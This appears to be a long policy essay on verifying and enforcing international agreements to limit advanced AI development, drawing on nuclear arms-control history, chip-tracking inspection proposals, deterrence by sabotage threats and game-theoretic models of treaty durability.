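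The United States takes most of the early risk by publishing what it knows, while China takes more of the later risk as it comes to depend on chips that it could lose. If the destruction didn't happen, however, China would keep both the knowledge and the chips. Forethought fears that China could then win the race, but thinks Plan A reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it increases the danger of China winning.

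Kokotajlo has more recently suggested that the United States regulate its own companies first, which carries some of the same risk. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman lost bargaining power in late 1945 by committing himself to international control before getting anything for it. But Congress can repeal a domestic rule if China does not respond, so domestic regulation is a safer first move than publishing algorithms.

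Forethought applies similar reasoning to the rest of Plan A and would reverse its order. Governments would first stop building chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, they could allow more chips later. This order has drawbacks, because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and AIs that gain their ability from extra computing power may be easier to understand than those that gain it from better software. But a government that starts by building data centres and later regrets it would have to persuade people to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

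## Verification and the secrets it exposes

Small steps protect a government only if it detects the other side's cheating before taking the next step. That usually means looking inside the other country. Inspectors searching for forbidden weapons will also see other things, such as the layout of an air base or a half-empty ammunition store. Governments have sometimes refused inspections for this reason even when they had no forbidden weapons to hide.

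### What inspections give away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely save themselves the expense of an arms race by agreeing at the start on the outcome it would produce. Fear of secret cheating can be only part of the explanation, because a government could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Something must also stop governments from granting that access.

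In the model, one state can arm and another monitors it. Under a deal, the first state refrains from arming, and the second offers it better terms in their other disputes in return. For the deal to hold, monitoring must catch cheating often enough that arming in secret isn't worthwhile. But it must not reveal so much about the first state that the second would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

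If we ignore the model's discount on future gains, the first condition is:

(*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*) × *R* ≥ *sG* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, *d* is the chance that monitors detect a failed attempt, and *R* is the largest reward the deal can offer. *G* is what the cheater gains by arming, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. The cheater loses the reward if monitors catch it, and also if it succeeds, because in the model a newly armed state will show its strength.

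Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything in dispute is worth 100. Without a deal, the monitoring state gets 60, the other gets 20, and they waste the remaining 20 on arms or war. A secret programme costs 1, has a 20 percent chance of success and would raise the cheater's share from 20 to 85. Its expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 65 − 1, or 12. The deal can offer a reward of at most 20, so deterring the cheater requires at least a 60 percent chance of losing it. The cheater also gives up the reward if the programme succeeds, which accounts for 20 percentage points, so monitors must detect at least half of failed attempts to supply the other 40.

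The inspected state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 32 to it in this example. The deal can therefore leave the monitoring state with 68 at most. A deal is possible if good enough inspections would make an attack worth 60 to that state, but not if they would reveal enough to make it worth 75, because the two sides would then need 107 out of 100 between them. Less intrusive inspections would not help if they missed too much cheating.

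If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspectors would report a violation at once, so the victim would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

This is encouraging for anyone who fears a sudden AI breakout, but only if the deal itself has not made a breakout faster. Forethought objects that Plan A would make one faster by letting the world accumulate chips and unused algorithms.

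Zaidi and Dafoe's account suggests that the Baruch Plan had trouble with both conditions. The American consultants thought inspectors would miss too much, but the international ownership they preferred would have put foreigners in charge of mines and factories across the Soviet Union. Stalin opposed even inspectors, and he had a good military reason. American planners had little idea where to aim their bombs, and an authority with staff at every important atomic site could have helped them find targets.

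American officials also worried about exposing their own secrets. In a 1951 report, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but risk more "sensitive disclosures by the US". The CIA recommended limiting inspections, although it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

### How often this has prevented agreements

According to Coe and Vaynman, states have nearly always armed without agreed limits. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on militaries. Few Cold War treaties limited the weapons that cost the most, so counting treaties makes arms control look less rare than it was.

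They test their explanation on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspections was a problem at some point in all three, but that does not mean it caused all of this spending.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places that mattered to Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the agency that hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

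American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not endangered him. That is hard to know, because he also planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship in the open, so spies could count them. Some ships were somewhat over the limit, and spies could miss this, but governments thought it mattered little. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".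 Ministers feared that France would stop relying on British protection if it knew.

The most useful precedent for AI is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Satellites could easily miss the missiles' mobile launchers, so the United States at first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen its stealth technology and manufacturing methods.

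The Americans then proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States thought the checks were good enough. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals wanted secrecy mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. The sensor and this change of mind together made an agreement possible, although the need to eliminate the missiles had not changed.

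### Whether AI is in a dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is much harder to control than missiles. Writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. The idea comes from their 2023 work, which compared weapon technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to see.

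| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to control | Warships and aircraft: inspections are risky, but states can do without close ones |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need close inspections but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons and military drones: states need close inspections and can't tolerate them |

Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The same software can route parcels or military supplies, and a government could hide weapons work inside a civilian project. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but an inspector checking a general AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and information about how its owners use it, which could expose both military and commercial secrets.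 Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

They suggest that governments instead make military AI easier to recognise. Long-range rockets provide a precedent. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground. The silos were meant to protect the missiles from attack, but they also made the two kinds of rocket easier to tell apart.

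A cartel of leading states and companies could deliberately do something similar for AI. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run the systems on special chips or separate networks, and require explanations of the systems' decisions that people can check. The members would audit one another and sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules.

Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, such as timber. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also do some of the enforcement, as customs agencies do under the Kimberley Process for diamonds.

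A cheat would leave the watermark off, and the cartel would then have to search for unmarked military systems among civilian ones, which is the problem the watermark was meant to solve. Vaynman and Volpe hope that standards adopted early would make such deception harder. They also say that the cartel could work only if any secret lead were short, cheating brought limited advantages and the first country to reach human-level AI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. People who want a treaty against superintelligence mostly reject those assumptions.

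The dead-zone argument is also weaker against such a treaty than against a limit on AI weapons. MIRI's draft would ban large training runs for everyone, so inspectors would need to find large groups of chips and learn whether anyone was training on them, but not whether a model was for the army or a bank. Chips are physical objects, and a big data centre is hard to mistake for anything else. But AI's wide use is still a problem, because inspectors who enter data centres may be exposed to the secrets of companies, armies and intelligence agencies.

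The two sides also disagree about whether AI has supply bottlenecks. Vaynman and Volpe think it lacks the bottlenecks of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories, and they point out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. DeepSeek's success shows the controls were leaky or too weak, but the company still trained its models on Nvidia's chips.

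### How inspectors could check AI

Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, think verification is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the draft, inspectors would find existing chips, track new ones, check how owners use them and look for forbidden research.

The search for existing chips would start with the biggest sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep without monitoring, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

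Each government would therefore have to find the smaller clusters in its own country, using compulsory registration, sales records and the police, while foreign inspectors checked its work. Sales records are useful even for finding a secret government project, since it probably bought its chips from a seller who kept accounts. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared data centre.

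New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. China's growing chip industry complicates this, because the United States would need reliable monitoring inside Chinese factories.

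Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell whether someone is training a new model or running an existing one. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so a data centre with slow network cables can run models but not train large ones. Like the missile sensor of 1987, this method answers the question without showing inspectors what the chips are working on. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or have operators declare their computations and then rerun them to check. If these methods were not good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

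Inspectors would find it harder to check what an existing model is doing, which matters because a model could help design a more powerful one. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable enough to contribute much, and they were unsure how difficult such checks would be. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so this weakness in verification has become more serious.

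Inspectors could already use many of the simpler methods, including satellite images, site visits, cameras and slow cables. Chips that securely report their use remotely need more work. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that the best versions would take two to five years to develop, although less secure ones might be ready in months. Writing more than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They think engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Until such chips are ready, the draft depends on people at the data centres.

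Research is the hardest to check because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft relies on there being few experts to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report violations anonymously, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum.

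Iraq's history suggests that insiders can reveal what inspectors miss, since outsiders learned of much of its hidden weapons work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But he left because of a family quarrel, and treaty designers can't count on defections like that. A government may also see a rival's protection of whistleblowers as little different from recruiting spies.

If members suspected a hidden site, they could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would not prove cheating, as Iraq showed.

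Progress in algorithms makes verification harder. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would be too many. Home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. The draft bans research on better algorithms to prevent this, but its checks on research are its least reliable, and its checks on chips, the most reliable, would stop working if the research checks failed.

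The scheme would also expose many secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy by telling a country's rivals only whether it was complying. MIRI's technical body would instead pass everything it learned to both the United States and China. It would see all the code and data for medium-sized training runs. The draft would also gather chips in known places, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary, which would make each country easier to attack.

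This is more tolerable than it sounds, partly because both countries would be exposed and a halt would make the secrets of medium-sized training runs less valuable. Military and intelligence data centres could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. Those sites would probably still cause the most trouble, because they hold the secrets that governments most want to protect and would be good places to hide a forbidden project.

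### What different agreements would need to check

An agreement needs more checking when a country could gain more by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when a country already has a hundred. A ban on superintelligence is like the limit of zero, since one successful secret project could defeat its purpose.

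| | Comprehensive ban | Joint laboratory with a monopoly | Incident-notification deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members must check** | That nobody has hidden chip clusters or does banned training or research | The same outside the laboratory, and that nobody steals its models or methods | That governments report serious incidents promptly and truthfully |
| **What the checks expose** | Data centres, chip factories and researchers' work | All of these, and the newest AI methods to the laboratory's staff | Mostly what each government chooses to report |
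| **Harm if one violation goes unnoticed** | Possibly catastrophic | Possibly catastrophic, and perhaps sooner | Usually limited |

A joint laboratory would make some checks easier, because each member could have its own scientists inside. Members would still need to search for secret projects elsewhere. The laboratory could also make those projects more dangerous, because a member that stole its latest model would start from the frontier, while a cheat under a ban would start from older technology.

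A deal to report AI incidents, such as a channel between the United States and China, needs far less verification. Neither government could be sure that the other's companies had reported every accident, but hiding one would seldom bring a large military advantage. Even a modest chance of a leak might therefore keep most reports honest. The reports could still embarrass a government or reveal a weakness in its systems, so governments would probably leave out technical details.

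In Scher and colleagues' staged route, governments test their methods for checking chips before the full limits take effect. Governments that start with small agreements could do the same, perhaps by letting each other test monitoring devices at a few ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would see fewer military secrets. Such a deal would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it would give inspectors little practice in finding hidden chips.

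## Who would punish a violation

Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody else has to act on the report. A central authority might punish the violator as a court punishes a criminal, which is the approach Baruch wanted. The other parties might retaliate, with anything from sanctions to an attack. Or the violator might lose what the agreement gave it, such as a supply of chips or the other side's restraint.

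### The quarrel over the veto

In his speech of June 1946, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and listed five offences, from illegally possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. He thought there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore asked the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their vetoes on this one subject.

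Baruch did not specify the punishment, and left the nations to make it as serious as they wished. Zaidi and Dafoe write that it could have included atomic attack. The delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

Dean Acheson, whose committee had produced the original plan, and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto would hardly matter, because cooperation in the United Nations would collapse if a great power broke the treaty. Henry Wallace made the same argument publicly that September. Once one country had violated the treaty, he said, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, and no veto could stop them.

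Acheson explained his view on 2 November to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Acheson as saying that no "marshal or sheriff" could enforce the law automatically and that talk of enforcement was "really paper talk". The only violator Americans worried about, he said, was the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, the world would split almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, and there would be war. He contrasted this with the opium trade, where the violators were individuals whom governments could easily punish, and said that governments could hardly be expected to police themselves.

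Acheson still wanted an enforcement system, as long as nobody relied on it too heavily. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* objected more bluntly that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept punishment.

The critics were right about great powers, but the rule against vetoes would have mattered more for a smaller country that a great power wanted to protect. Without the rule, the Soviet Union could have vetoed the punishment of an ally. The rule also mattered to Moscow because the United States and its friends dominated the Security Council. A physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. Without a Soviet veto, an American-led war could have had United Nations approval. Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was vital that he had little room to compromise.

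By the autumn, Baruch's own staff, Acheson told Ross, hoped to use Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence, and to treat it as an obligation as well. The principles put to the vote in December still barred any country from using a veto to protect a wilful violator. But they added, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows, that a grave violation might give other countries the right to defend themselves. In the worst case, punishment would therefore depend on which countries were willing to fight.

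### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans were willing to fight without waiting for a treaty. George Eliot's ultimatum of 1949 was one of several such proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. The political scientist James Burnham proposed subverting the Soviet state and, if that failed, bombing it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threats of war despite his pacifist sympathies. According to someone who heard him speak, he argued that the two powers would fight sooner or later and that the war would be far worse once both had the bomb.

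Wallace warned Truman in 1946 that some military thinkers wanted a preventive war. The secretaries of war and the navy replied that they knew of "no responsible officer" who had ever suggested attacking Russia, according to Press' *U.S. Foreign Policy* (1946). Their reply is hard to reconcile with what the three generals said, although the generals may have said it later.

The United States never attacked the Soviet Union, partly because the public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. Many officials were so confident of their lead that they opposed even a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and many thought alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion. An attack would also have been difficult, because the armed forces had only 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered.

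A limited strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe crudely estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviets, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people among America's allies, and tens of thousands of Americans in combat. They have no clear source for these figures, but the danger to Europe was plain at the time.

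Punishing a great power by force was about as easy as it will ever be when only the United States had nuclear weapons, which suggests that similar threats against today's nuclear powers would be hard to believe. But the Soviet Union had not broken any treaty, and Washington knew very little about its bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think that reliable news of Soviet progress could have set off a war. The job of treaty inspectors would be to provide such news, so a government might be readier to use force against a proven violator than Washington was in the 1940s.

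### Threats against chips and data centres

MIRI's draft treaty starts with milder penalties. Scher and colleagues list export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of a forbidden project. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could either bring in other AI developers or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

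That is plausible for most countries, which depend on the two powers for advanced chips. The draft also covers the case of a company that breaks the rules against its government's wishes. The company's executives are individuals, like Acheson's opium dealers, so national law can punish them.

A violation would be hardest to punish if the American or Chinese government supported the project. Either government could block a council decision against itself, so the other would have to act on its own intelligence and its own reading of inspectors' reports. It could impose sanctions, but the United States has already used part of that penalty by restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. If an agreement relaxed those restrictions, the United States could reimpose them after a violation. The only option beyond sanctions is disrupting the project, which could mean attacking a nuclear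 power.

Plan A tries to make it easier for the United States and China to disrupt each other's computing, an arrangement Kokotajlo and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought explains that American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could then stop American computing without bombing American soil, which is a more credible threat than a missile strike on Virginia, and the United States would have similar power over China.

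Carrying it out would still mean heavy losses for the side that did so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that each side can destroy the other's computing power only if it is willing to lose its own. By 2040 much of both economies might depend on those data centres. Friedman also objects that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable.

The loss would also be unequal, because China would be left with far smaller reserves of chips. Punishing an American violation would badly hurt China's own position, whereas punishing a Chinese one would put the United States further ahead. China's threat to punish is therefore less believable than the American one, and the United States might be tempted to find a violation.

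The penalty is also badly suited to small offences. Neither government is likely to wreck both countries' AI industries over a few thousand hidden chips, although it might be possible to switch off only some of the other side's data centres. A secret project would presumably be outside Mongolia, so destroying the declared data centres would cost the violator a great deal but leave the secret project running.

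*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threats of this kind already deter the leading AI powers without any treaty. A state racing for dominance endangers every other state, either by losing control of its AI or by succeeding. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a physical strike on a data centre. If every government expects this, none will risk an outright bid for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

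There is little evidence that the threat of attack deters superintelligence projects. Hendrycks and colleagues note that several companies already have projects that aim eventually to build superintelligence, so the threat has not stopped them from starting. It might still stop a government that is closer to succeeding, but nobody has said how close a project must get before it would be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing a cyberattack a manageable technical problem, but they class deciding when to use it, signalling that decision and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution.

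In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a defence analyst at RAND, considers the same threats from the target's side and asks how a country could deter attacks on its AI projects. A large missile strike would be obvious, and a nuclear-armed victim might respond with enormous force. Sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations are easier to hide, so the attacker may not fear retaliation. But attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, and the American AI industry is so large and spread out that a few small physical attacks would not cripple it.

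A rival trying to stop an American project therefore risks war most with the attacks most likely to work, while its safest attacks might only delay the project. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning because, as James Fearon notes in the same collection, the operator of a penetrated system may not know whether an enemy or its own mistake caused a failure. A company whose training run crashed might fix the problem and start again.

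Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make sabotage less likely to end in war, such as building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them. A government that wanted to protect its project would have reason to do the opposite. Mueller mentions placing possible targets near civilians as one way to make the threat of escalation more credible. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because private companies own most of it, which is a problem for Plan A as well.

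Mueller also worries that leaders will act on false beliefs about AI. China might attack because it wrongly thought an American company was about to build a decisive weapon. Or it might do nothing about a real bid for dominance because its leaders thought the claims were hype, or expected to copy the result and make better use of it. Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will do. Following that advice could weaken a system that works only if rivals are frightened enough to act.

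Fearon doubts that AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. He expects a well-prepared nuclear state to keep its ability to strike back, and to respond to a serious enough threat by risking nuclear war. If he is right, governments have less reason to attack a rival's AI project, but there are also limits to what a coalition could force a nuclear-armed violator to do, even if the coalition had better AI.

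### Penalties that governments will carry out

Incremental agreements mostly rely on a simpler penalty, in which each side stops keeping its promises if the other does. Suppose the United States eases some export controls in return for Chinese reports on dangerous AI incidents. If the reports stop, Washington can restore the controls at little risk, without a vote or proof that would satisfy a court.

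Mueller notes that some retaliation is credible because it is in the victim's own interest. For example, when one side stops keeping its half of a bargain, the other side usually benefits from stopping too. He also thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour.

Withdrawing from a treaty may not punish the violator much, and may even benefit it. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and kept the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed it to build such missiles itself but also freed Russia to deploy them openly. The threat of withdrawal was believable, since the United States carried it out, but it did not make Russia comply.

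Relying on withdrawal as the punishment is tolerable in a deal to report AI incidents, where a violation does limited harm. But if China secretly built superintelligence, announcing that it was leaving the agreement would not help the United States.

### Barrett's result

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a pollution treaty if no authority could make them. He found that many would stay only when countries gain little by cooperating, and that only a few would stay when they have much to gain. Treaties enforced only by their members therefore tend to have few members or achieve little.

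A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten identical countries share the same air. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to each of them, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so each member of a three-country treaty cuts three units, and each member of a ten-country treaty cuts ten. With no treaty, every country ends up with a net benefit of 9.5.

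| Members | Cut by each member | What a member gets | What it would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

All ten would be far better off in a treaty of ten, but each would do even better by leaving it. If one leaves, the other nine cut nine units each instead of ten, so the leaver loses 18 from the dirtier air but saves 49.5 in costs. In a treaty of three, a leaver loses 4 and saves 4, so it gains nothing by leaving, and three is the largest membership for which this is true.

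Nobody would believe the nine if they threatened to abandon the treaty altogether when anyone left, because they would each get 41.5 by carrying on without the leaver and only 9.5 by giving up. Baruch's punishment had a similar flaw, since the countries that carried it out would have had to fight a war. In later work Barrett found that more countries will stay if the treaty requires less of each.

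The result assumes that countries are all alike and do not pay one another to join, that outsiders enjoy the cleaner air as much as members do, and that everyone can see who has left. It also assumes that the remaining members adjust their cuts to suit themselves, and that the treaty is not linked to trade or anything else members could withhold. Barrett later showed that a credible ban on trade with outsiders can keep everyone in, which helps explain the success of the Montreal Protocol.

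Some of these assumptions might not hold for an AI agreement, which would help. The United States and China could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, so outsiders would not get the agreement's benefits without joining. The two powers could also begin with a treaty between only themselves. If either left, the treaty would end, and the other would have a strong reason to stop restraining itself. That would make the threat to abandon the agreement believable, unlike the threat by the nine countries in the example.

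Other assumptions in Barrett's model would fail more dangerously. Countries in the model leave openly, and the others can respond before the leaver gains much. But a government could cheat on an AI agreement in secret and might gain a decisive advantage before anyone responded.

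## How long each kind of agreement would last

An agreement can also fail openly, when a government gives notice and leaves or when the technology outgrows the rules. Durability is the chance that an agreement, once operating, keeps restraining its parties over a stated period. For that to happen, the treaty normally has to stay in force, its parties have to comply, and its rules have to keep fitting the technology.

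A treaty can pass one of these tests and fail another. The United States never ratified SALT II, but it and the Soviet Union kept roughly to the treaty's limits until 1986. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stayed in force until February 2026, although inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 became outdated because it bound the United States and Russia but not China, which by the 2010s had a large force of the missiles that the other two had given up.

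An AI treaty's rules could go out of date much faster. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, then in five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Even if everyone complied with a cap at 10^24 FLOP, it could still allow models far more capable than those it was meant to prevent.

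### Why lasting deals are harder to reach

A longer-lasting deal is easier to enforce but harder to agree on, as Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Other scholars had argued that a long future helps cooperation, because a state that expects decades of dealings has more to lose by cheating. Fearon agreed but pointed out that states must first choose which deal to enforce. Usually both sides would prefer any of several deals to none, but they disagree about which is best. If the choice will bind them for decades, even slightly better terms are worth a lot, so each side waits for the other to give in.

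In his model, two states choose between two deals, each of which favours one of them. Both hold out, going without the benefits of an agreement, until one concedes. They then have to keep the deal. If one cheats, it benefits until the other notices, and then cooperation ends for good.

The average wait is the difference in value between the two deals, divided by the product of the discount rate *r* and the sum of what each state would gain by conceding. The discount rate is how much less a state values each year than the one before. It is low when a government cares about the distant future and expects the deal to last.

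In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, gains 1 a year under the better deal, and gets 0 under the worse one. Each state would therefore gain 5 a year by conceding, and the average wait for an agreement is 1/(10*r*) years. If cheating takes a year to detect, his condition for enforcement implies that the state with the worse deal will keep to it as long as cheating brings no more than 5/(e^*r* − 1) a year.

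| Discount rate | Most that cheating can bring before the deal breaks | Average wait for agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 a year | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 48 a year | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 98 a year | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 248 a year | 5 years | 18% |

Halving the discount rate from 10 to 5 percent doubles the temptation the deal can withstand, but also doubles the wait. A long future can therefore cause a stalemate, but it doesn't always. These waits are the longest averages the model allows, and in some versions of the game one state concedes at once. Fearon also admits that the theory gives no clear answer when states can offer compromises between the two deals.

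Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive. He offers broad comparisons because he had no good way to measure how much different governments discount the future. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military production forever, and he called the greater American potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was costly, but he thought the Soviet Union would have to give in first. Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades, and a border settlement would be close to permanent. By contrast, central banks often agree quickly to support a currency together, because the arrangement will be short.

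A comprehensive AI settlement meant to last for decades would discourage cheating, because each side would have a lot to lose. It would also be harder to negotiate, because the United States and China would be bargaining over who leads in AI for a generation. An agreement for two or three years settles much less, so a government can more easily accept terms it dislikes. But its future benefits are also smaller, so they do less to discourage cheating unless both sides expect to renew it.

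Even the helpful half of the result depends on a fairly stable balance of power. The political scientist Dustin Tingley finds that when bargaining strength is shifting, a longer expected future can make war more likely. The more the side that expects to weaken cares about the future, the more reason it has to act early. AI could shift the balance faster than most technologies, so a treaty meant to last for decades might frighten a government that expected to fall behind under it.

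### How nuclear treaties ended

The length written into a nuclear treaty has been a poor guide to how long it would last.

| Treaty | Term in the text | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Unlimited | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
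| New START | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | 2011–2026 | It expired |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, made unlimited in 1995 | Since 1970 | North Korea left in 2003 and the rest stayed |

Both of the "unlimited" treaties that ended let a party leave on six months' notice if it judged for itself that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001. Nobody had accused the United States of cheating, but its government no longer wanted the treaty's rules. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states, which had not been the main worry in 1972.

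New START lasted as long as its text allowed. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked out a successor. Donald Trump turned him down and let the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a new one, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a new kind of arms control that would include China.

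Arms control specialists Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. They also noted a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that there was still no dialogue when the six months ended.

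This looks like the holding out that Fearon described, with Washington giving up an available deal in the hope of a better one. But the better deal needs China's consent, and China has little reason to give it. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 of his own.

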